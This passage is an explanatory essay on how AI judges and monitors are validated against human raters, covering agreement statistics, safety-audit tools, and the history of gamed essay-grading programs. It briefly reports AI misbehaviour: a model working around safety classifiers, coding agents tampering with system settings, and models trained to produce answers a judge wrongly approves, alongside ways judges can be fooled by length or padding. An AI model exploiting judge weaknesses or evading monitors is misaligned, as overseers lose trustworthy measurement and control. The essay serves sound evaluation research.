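# When AI Evaluators Agree with Humans for the Wrong Reasons

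## What is an AI judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares the outputs of AI models in place of a human rater. Human rating is slow and expensive, and simple text matching is a poor substitute because free-form answers seldom match a stored answer word for word. AI judges are cheap enough to run at large scale. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges over five weeks in spring 2026.

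Before relying on a judge, developers usually validate it by running it on items that people have already labelled and counting how often the verdicts match. But two raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A judge may agree with people because it identifies correct answers, or because it rates long answers higher and the correct answers in that set happen to be long.

### What a judge receives and returns

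Every judge takes an item and a criterion and returns a verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write this as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from a fixed, ordered set. Three formats are common in practice.

The simplest kind of judgment is a single score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge receives one question and one response and must rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It first writes an analysis, called its rationale, and then gives a whole number. Developers often add a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that score an answer 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether it fails to match the reference, matches it partly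 or matches it exactly.

In a comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. It doesn't have to distinguish a score of 6 from a 7, but its verdict is only relative, so the winner may still be a bad answer.

Some rubrics break the judgement into criteria, and the judge answers yes or no on each. Each test item can have its own list of criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites benchmarks that use rubrics for instruction-following, medical chat and the replication of research papers. Other rubrics describe a series of score levels and ask the judge to choose one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question.

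A reward model also evaluates answers, but it learns to do so from human preferences. Its developers typically train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they like better, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. They then use its scores to train another model. A reward model usually isn't given a written criterion, as a judge is, so it relies on whatever features of the answers predicted the raters' choices.

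In either case, the developers want to measure some quality, such as correctness, harmfulness or completeness, which measurement theorists call the construct. A surface cue is a feature that can accompany the construct without being part of it, such as length, formatting, or a label naming the author. Which features count as surface depends on the criterion. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an edit to a text's register should change the verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether a claim is well calibrated.

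### Where oversight depends on judges

Safety evaluations use judges to decide whether an output breaks a rule. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, such as by tampering with system settings. It compares the verdicts of several judges with those of human annotators.

Alignment audits look for broader tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and cooperation with harmful requests. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, released an open-source audit tool called Petri. An auditor model simulates scenarios for the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. People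 could not read all the transcripts themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the alignment assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 generated tens of thousands of evaluation transcripts, while experts reviewed hundreds by hand.

Developers also use judges in training, by turning their verdicts on a rubric into rewards for the model. Xu and colleagues note that this is attractive in domains where nobody can check answers mechanically. The model then learns from the judge's errors, which would otherwise only distort a report.

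AI judges also monitor models in use. Anthropic screens its internal traffic with an automated pipeline, which found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. OpenAI runs monitors on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The items with known labels form the label set, and agreement is the share of them on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. This number is easy to inflate. For example, if a monitored behaviour occurs in one completion out of 10,000, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99.99% of the time.

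Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement to expect by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, we multiply the share of items to which the judge gives each label by the share to which the human rater gives it, then add the products. This is how often the two would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels without regard to the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

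Suppose there are two labels and both raters use each label half the time. Then chance agreement is pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and agreement of 85% gives κ = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70. Now suppose both raters call 90% of items safe. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% gives κ = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real label set that is similarly lopsided, with 83 violations among 1,000 responses. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 acceptable responses. The table lists this judge's agreement and kappa, calculated from those counts, beside the invented cases.

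| Case | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, split 50:50 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Collot and colleagues' judge, 8.3% violations | 84.7% | 75.4% | 0.38 |
| Two labels, split 90:10 | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |
| A judge that calls all 1,000 responses acceptable | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0 |

The useless judge in the last row has the highest agreement of the four.

Agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compared judges with one another. In its main dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.45. In a second experiment, their agreement fell to 83.7%, but their kappa rose to 0.49.

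Kappa can also mislead when the correct answer is always in the same position. RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Its standard loader for judges that write out their verdicts puts every chosen answer first, so the right verdict is always "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement whatever the judge does, and Norman and colleagues report that kappa is exactly 0 for every judge. When they shuffled the order of the answers, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

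Rare labels cause a milder form of the same problem. On *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involve reading files and −0.02 for exhausting computing resources, which the agents rarely did. With so few positive cases, a few disagreements determine kappa, so a value near zero is weak evidence of whether the judge is good or bad. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures.

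Agreement and kappa should also cover the same items. On MT-Bench, a 2023 set of chat comparisons, Norman and colleagues report 84.9% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement among three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), but the kappa formula does not support this. If the three labels were equally common, pₑ would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the ties, which their agreement figure leaves out.

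A pooled kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Which way the errors go

Neither agreement nor kappa separates missed violations from false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of actual violations that the judge flags, and the true negative rate is the share of acceptable items that it passes. For the judge in the table, these are 0.76 and 0.85. Collot and colleagues compare it with a second judge, whose rates are 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge has higher agreement (89.5%) and higher kappa (0.42), but it misses 36 of the 83 violations, while the first misses 20. Collot and colleagues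 prefer the first because its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is higher (0.81 against 0.75).

This average matters because it determines how much of a real difference between two models the judge will detect. If the models' true violation rates differ, the judge will measure that difference multiplied by (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1). For the first judge the factor is 0.61, so a real gap of ten points shows up as about six. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, which may well be false for a judge that responds to style.

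Errors also shift scores when they all go in the same direction. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still put a model's score ten points too high if every disagreement is a wrong answer marked right. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges on marking answers to trivia questions, on which human raters almost always agreed. Even the best judges gave some models scores that differed from the human scores by up to five points.

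When a judge returns a graded score, its true positive rate depends on the threshold its users set for calling an item a violation. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable item, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the share of violations in the set.

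AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so being uniformly too harsh doesn't lower a judge's AUROC. Correlation with human scores can also stay high when a judge is too harsh. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points below people, which has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45.

### A judge that looks only at length

All these measures use the human labels as the standard, and none of them captures how the judge reached its verdict. A small invented example shows how much this can matter.

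In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, the longer answer is better in 80 pairs and the shorter one is better in 20. Human raters pick the better answer 95% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 60% of the time when it is the shorter one, because the extra length of the worse answer misleads them.

Two judges compare the answers in the same pairs. The length judge always picks the longer answer. The quality judge responds to the construct itself. It picks the better answer 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, and its mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes. The expected counts are as follows.

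| | 80 pairs, longer is better | 20 pairs, shorter is better | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the better answer | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Length judge picks the better answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Quality judge picks the better answer | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Length judge agrees with raters | 76 | 8 | **84** |
| Quality judge agrees with raters | 68.8 | 11.6 | **80.4** |

The quality judge is right more often than the length judge, and slightly more often than the raters, but it agrees with the raters less often than the length judge does. In the 20 pairs where the shorter answer is better, the raters wrongly choose the longer answer 8 times, and the length judge agrees with them all 8 times. Across all 100 pairs, the raters make 12 mistakes. The quality judge gets about 11 of those pairs right, and each one counts as a disagreement.

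A bigger label set with the same 80-to-20 mix would not help, because it would only make the length judge's lead more certain. Kappa, as people normally compute it, does not help either. If the order of the answers is random, each judge picks "first" and "second" about equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5. The length judge is still ahead, with a kappa of 0.68 against 0.61 for the quality judge.

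One way to detect the length judge with kappa is to record each verdict as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "first" or "second". The length judge then gives the same label every time, so its kappa drops to 0, while the quality judge gets 0.42. But nobody would record verdicts this way unless they already suspected that the judge was choosing by length.

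## Why is agreement with people accepted as proof that a judge works?

The length judge is an invented worst case. People who validate judges by agreement know that such shortcuts are possible, but they have a serious argument for relying on agreement anyway. Suppose a developer needs to know which of 10,000 chatbot answers are helpful. Running code shows whether it works, but no such check exists for helpfulness. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct label for questions like this.

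Human raters disagree with one another, and none of them matches the majority every time. A developer can therefore reasonably expect a judge only to agree with the raters about as often as they agree among themselves. A judge that does so can replace one rater, and the results should be about as good and far cheaper.

Developers don't usually check human raters' reasons either. Han and colleagues recruited professionals with degrees and relevant expertise, and let them start on the real data only after they had reached 80% accuracy in a pilot phase of 350 tasks. This also validates raters by agreement, so asking more of a model looks like a double standard. A sceptic can reply that a person who passes the pilot has almost certainly read the answers, whereas a model may have found a shortcut that no person would use, though this claim about models needs its own evidence.

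### GPT-4 and the first human benchmark

The practice goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Users at the time clearly preferred the new chatbots to the raw language models they were built on, but standard multiple-choice benchmarks barely distinguished the two. Human ratings captured the difference, and Zheng and colleagues called them the gold standard but wanted something cheaper.

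MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to maths. Six models answered them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 compared the same answers. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with a human voter was 66%, and agreement between two human voters was 63%.

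A judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do should agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each voter picks the better answer with probability a, and voters make their mistakes independently. Two voters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so their 81% agreement implies that a is about 0.89. A judge with accuracy b agrees with a voter with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so GPT-4's 85% agreement with voters implies that b is about 0.94. On these assumptions, GPT-4 was more accurate than the graduate students.

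The inference depends heavily on mistakes being independent. In the invented set of 100 pairs, where all the raters lean towards longer answers, two raters would agree on 82.8% of pairs. The length judge is above that benchmark at 84%, while the quality judge is below it at 80.4%.

Zheng and colleagues also had some evidence beyond matching votes. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the voter its judgment. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own choice. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4's judgments pointed out something the voters had missed or gave persuasive explanations for verdicts that were no better than theirs.

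The same paper documents biases that later researchers studied in more detail. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so 24% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, but only 3 times when given a reference answer.

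Agreement could be high despite all this partly because of which votes were counted. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties, and the 85% figure excludes ties. It covers 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human vote. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models, Claude reached 84% by the same method, but on fewer than half of the comparisons. Many of the pairs that were counted were also easy to judge. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. Developers now mostly want to compare models that are close in quality, so the 70% figure is the relevant one.

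Zheng and colleagues wrote that their paper, which was about helpfulness, "largely neglects safety". They expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness.

### Formal tests for replacing a rater

"About as well as people agree with each other" is a loose standard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns it into a statistical test that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows for items with fixed labels.

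1. Set one rater aside. On each item, count how many of the other raters agree with the judge, and how many agree with the rater who was set aside.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because human labels cost more than the judge's, and experts' labels most of all.
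4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset originally used to argue for AI judges. This failure is only limited evidence against AI judges, because the MT-Bench sample had only about two expert labels per item. When one expert was set aside, the judge and that expert were usually scored on how well they matched a single other person, which made the comparison noisy.

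A pass on a whole dataset can also hide failures on parts of it. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for fixed labels, the best possible judge under their test is one that always predicts the raters' majority vote. They compare judges by average advantage probability, the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. With three raters per pair, the length judge in the invented example would score about 0.96 and the quality judge about 0.92, because the length judge is better at predicting the majority.

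Omar and colleagues removed the requirement that the same people label every item. Their test draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and checks that disagreement grows by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. No judge passed on a dataset about loneliness, although people agreed almost perfectly on it.

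One of these datasets, CIFAR-10H, offers unusually direct support for the argument from agreement. It consists of small photographs with known contents, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreement was an excellent guide to accuracy here, but the average human rater labels these photographs correctly 94% of the time, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test of this kind.

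The test is also of little use when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected agreement among the raters fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets on preferences between AI outputs were below that.

Han and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, asked whether a judge would stand out in a group of human raters. They put each judge in a group with three people, computed kappa for every pair, and expressed the judge's average as a z-score:

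z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and one above 1 as "super-consistent". On 1,994 answers to factual questions, where the average kappa between people was 0.80, 36 of 54 judges correlated well enough with the human scores to qualify. Of these, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

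The z-score makes small differences look large. With three people, there are only three human kappas to estimate the spread from, and the published scores imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Qwen3-30B, with a kappa of 0.780, had a z-score of −0.04, while Mixtral 8x22B, with a kappa of 0.813, had a z-score of 1.45 and, unlike Qwen3-30B, counted as super-consistent. Han and colleagues say that super-consistency could mean greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex judgments.

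### How researchers validate safety judges now

Most validations in AI oversight are simpler than these tests. Researchers have people label a sample, then compute the judge's kappa against the human consensus or majority and compare it with the kappa between people.

Reese and colleagues' evaluation of replies to users with signs of psychosis is typical. Two people rated 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, and then settled their disagreements. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, and used judges to tell refusals from compliance. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) used a rotating set of judges to score how models handle difficult borderline cases, and three PhD researchers checked a sample.

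| Task | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Kappa, judge and human consensus or majority | Kappa, between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to signs of psychosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 448 verdicts | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| | Qwen | 448 verdicts | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| | Kimi K2 | 448 verdicts | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Refusals to help with misconduct | GPT-5.5 | 1,000 responses | 0.86 | 0.85–0.89 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,000 responses | 0.87 | 0.85–0.89 |
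| Borderline cases | Rotating set | 50 responses | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The last two columns are not quite comparable. The difference favours the judges, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than a single rater's labels and is therefore easier to agree with. If raters make independent mistakes, one rater's kappa against an accurate consensus is roughly the square root of the kappa between two raters. For the psychosis replies, a typical human rater's kappa against the consensus would be about 0.89, well above Gemini's 0.75. For refusals, Meguimtsop and colleagues also report kappas between one judge and one person, which can be compared directly with those between two people. These ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, so the judges do look interchangeable with the human raters on refusals.

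The raters' knowledge also matters. In the psychosis study, clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two raters had no clinical training. Gemini matched them perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to see in the text. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, which is harder to catch and arguably more important.

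When the judges and researchers disagreed on borderline cases, the judges usually rewarded answers that added caveats but still gave a definite conclusion, while the researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification or decline to answer. The overall agreement rate of 84% does not show this pattern.

Validating a judge can take up very little of a paper. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judges to decide, among other things, whether formulas proposed by 14 models respected known scientific constraints. Their main text reports agreement with experts as kappas of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77 for three judging tasks, each on 135 items labelled by five experts, and notes that each value falls within the range of agreement between the experts themselves.

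AI companies validate their audit tools in much the same way. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, which generates conversations designed to bring out a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage, and has a judge score each one. Its staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judges with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. Anthropic then used Opus 4.1 to evaluate 16 models on four behaviours. Each model had 100 conversations per behaviour, repeated three times, for a total of 19,200 conversations.

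Forty transcripts are weak evidence for that. They covered 12 behaviours, so three or four each, and the approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.86 is 0.75 to 0.92. Rank correlation is also an imperfect measure here, because it compares only the order of the scores, while Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, which also depends on how high the scores are. Anthropic partly answers this by noting that Opus 4.1 agreed with people especially well at the extremes of the scale.

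Bloom's second check tested whether it could detect known differences in behaviour, rather than whether it agreed with raters. Anthropic instructed models to show ten specific quirks, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary Claude models. It could for nine. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This check is stronger evidence than another few dozen labels would have been because it tests the whole pipeline.

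Some uses of a judge need less validation than others. In Petri, Anthropic's other audit tool, judges flag the most concerning transcripts for people to review. A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a reviewer may never see a transcript the judge wrongly scores as harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic described evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

### Estimating a rate without knowing the reasons

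Developers often want only a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that break a rule, and don't need to know whether any particular verdict is right. There is a good argument that the judge's reasons are irrelevant for this purpose.

A judge flags some real violations and, by mistake, some acceptable answers. If TPR and TNR are its true positive and true negative rates, then

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

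and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose both rates are 0.9 and the judge flags 30% of answers. The estimated violation rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. As a check, if 25 of 100 answers are violations, the judge flags on average 22.5 of them and 7.5 of the 75 acceptable answers, or 30 in total.

The formula doesn't depend on why the judge flags an answer. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and that test may respond to a substance that plays no part in causing the illness. Even a judge that flagged answers based only on their length would work, as long as its two error rates were known and it did better than chance.

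The correction can be large. The judge that Collot and colleagues preferred flagged 196 of 1,000 responses when only 83 were violations, so its raw rate was more than twice the true rate.

Correcting a judge's flag rate for its known errors is much less reliable when violations are rare, as they usually are in safety work. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 flags 12% of answers as violations. If its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.90, the estimated rate of violations is 2.5%. If its TNR is 0.92, the estimate is 4.9%, and if it is 0.88, the estimate is zero. A developer who measured the TNR on 100 acceptable answers would have a standard error of about 0.03, and so could not tell these cases apart.

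A more robust method is to have people label a random sample of the outputs the judge is measuring. If the judge flags 30% of all outputs, and in the sample it flags 31% while people flag 26%, the developer subtracts the five-point difference from 30% and gets 25%. This works however the judge reaches its verdicts, because the sample measures its errors on the same set of outputs. However, each measurement requires a new round of human labelling, which is much of the work the judge was supposed to save.

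Developers who reuse old error rates need the new material to resemble the label set and the judge's error rates to stay the same from one model to the next. Anthropic's system card, for instance, describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit. A difference that small could also come from the judge making slightly more mistakes on one model's writing style, so the judge's reasons for its verdicts matter here too.

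The human labels also have to be accurate. TPR and TNR compare the judge's labels with the raters' labels, so if the raters overlook a type of violation, the corrected rate will leave it out too.

And the correction applies only to rates. In the example with 30 flagged answers, a quarter of the flags are false alarms, and you can't tell from the formula which ones. This is a minor problem for a published percentage but a serious one when a developer blocks individual answers or uses each verdict as a reward in training. Training also breaks the assumption that error rates are stable, because the model learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves.

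## What has to be shown beyond agreement?

Researchers in educational testing debated this decades before AI judges existed, when the graders in question were computer programs that scored essays. The programs agreed with teachers about as well as teachers agreed with one another, but did so by counting things like commas and long words. Psychologists had already worked out a theory of what it takes to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure, in which agreement is one of several kinds of evidence.

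### Grading essays without reading them

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page explained in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) that a computer could not directly measure the qualities that matter to a human grader, such as an apt choice of words. He called these intrinsic qualities "trins", which are roughly constructs. The computer could only measure surface cues that tend to accompany them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He called these approximations "proxes".

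At least four teachers graded each of 272 school essays, and Page's program measured 30 proxes in each one. Page then used regression to find the combination of proxes that best predicted the teachers' grades. The best single predictors were the variation in word length (a correlation of 0.53 with the grades), average word length (0.51) and the use of common words (−0.48). Next were commas (0.34) and essay length (0.32). All 30 proxes combined had a correlation of 0.71 with the grades.

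For a stricter test, Page fitted the formula to 138 essays and used it to grade 138 others by different students. He labeled the computer and four human judges A to E and printed the correlations between them under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" All ten correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. Yet his programs largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words in each sentence would have left most of the measurements unchanged.

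Critics told Page that a computer might grade spelling and grammar but not creativity. He had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, and the same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings (0.78, after statistical corrections) better than the mechanics ratings (0.69). Word lengths and punctuation are unlikely to measure creativity better than they measure mechanics. The teachers may have given high marks for creativity to essays they found fluent.

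Page openly described this stage of the work as simulating human ratings "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Almost thirty years later, he told Education Week (1995) that "the 'proxes' do a good job".

Length has caused more trouble than any other cue. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, has used its own essay-grading program, e-rater, since 1999. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006), who both worked for ETS, warned that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human raters almost as often as the raters agree with each other, and wrote that such a system is clearly "not valid".

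Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT and a prominent critic of these programs, reports in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores on essays written in 25 minutes, about 20% when students have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. The correlation between length and score is therefore 0.63 to 0.77 for the 25-minute essays and at most 0.32 for the 72-hour ones. On ETS's own timed exams, the scores of two human raters had correlations of 0.70 to 0.79. A program that only counted words could therefore look nearly as good as a second rater on timed essays but be almost useless on coursework.

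### Essays written to fool the program

ETS then let its critics try to make e-rater fail. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained to writing experts how the program worked and asked them for essays that it would score too high or too low. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), reports that 27 people wrote 63 essays. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate and underrated 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate.

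The most effective trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic but included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The table compares these essays with ordinary ones that about 1,700 students wrote for another ETS study. It gives the share of scores that differed by no more than one point on the six-point scale.

| Essays | Two human raters | e-rater and a human rater |
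|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essays | 99% | 93% |
| Essays written to fool e-rater | 92% | 65% |

The human raters still mostly agreed with one another on the trick essays, so the essays were not just unusually hard to grade. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at 0.42 and 0.37. ETS could not have predicted this from the 93% figure for ordinary essays.

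ETS responded by adding filters for repetition and for essays that ignored the question. It also limited what e-rater could decide. On the GRE, a person scores each essay and e-rater checks the score. If the two disagree, a second person reads the essay, and only the human scores count. ETS also chose this policy because e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers later suggested that the program was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content.

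Perelman also had a computer write the essays. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One essay began, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports scores for 38 such essays he submitted to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman notes on his *BABEL Generator* page that one further essay got a 0 for being off topic.

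ETS responded by building a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a classifier that separated BABEL essays from sincere ones with 100% accuracy. Run on 434,656 real exam responses, it flagged 76, all of which human experts had already given the lowest score or marked as impossible to score. Perelman replied that no student could use the generator in an exam anyway. He worried that coaching schools would teach students to pad their essays and memorize rare words, which the detector wouldn't catch. He also noted that the newer e-rater still gave the nonsense moderate to high scores, including almost entirely 5s on one test of English as a foreign language. E-rater still didn't measure whether an essay made sense, even though ETS could now recognize one generator's output.

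Still, e-rater's scores were meaningful for students who wrote sincerely. ETS compared the scores of the 1,700 students with other evidence of their writing ability. E-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with grades in writing-intensive courses, against 0.29 for a single human rater's scores. For coursework samples graded by trained raters, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.31. A prox can carry real information about a trin as long as nobody has a reason to produce the prox on its own.

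### Language models that ignored half the question

Current AI judges can easily tell BABEL's nonsense from a real essay, so e-rater's particular failures don't carry over to them. But a model that can learn from meaning may still learn a shortcut if the shortcut gives the right labels. Research on natural language inference showed this well before AI judges became common.

In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Answering properly requires reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, yet it was right on about 67% of one standard dataset and 53% of another. Guessing the most common label would have been right only about a third of the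 time. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "never". Chen and colleagues have since run a similar check on the label sets for AI judges.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested what models did with both sentences. They suspected that models predicted that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the same words. This is usually true in the training data, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They built a dataset, HANS, where such shortcuts give the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four did very well when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared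 with 50% for guessing.

A follow-up by McCoy, Min and Linzen, *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), is even more relevant to validating judges. They trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only random factors such as the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The standard scores could not show which copies had learned to distinguish who did what.

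### Construct validity

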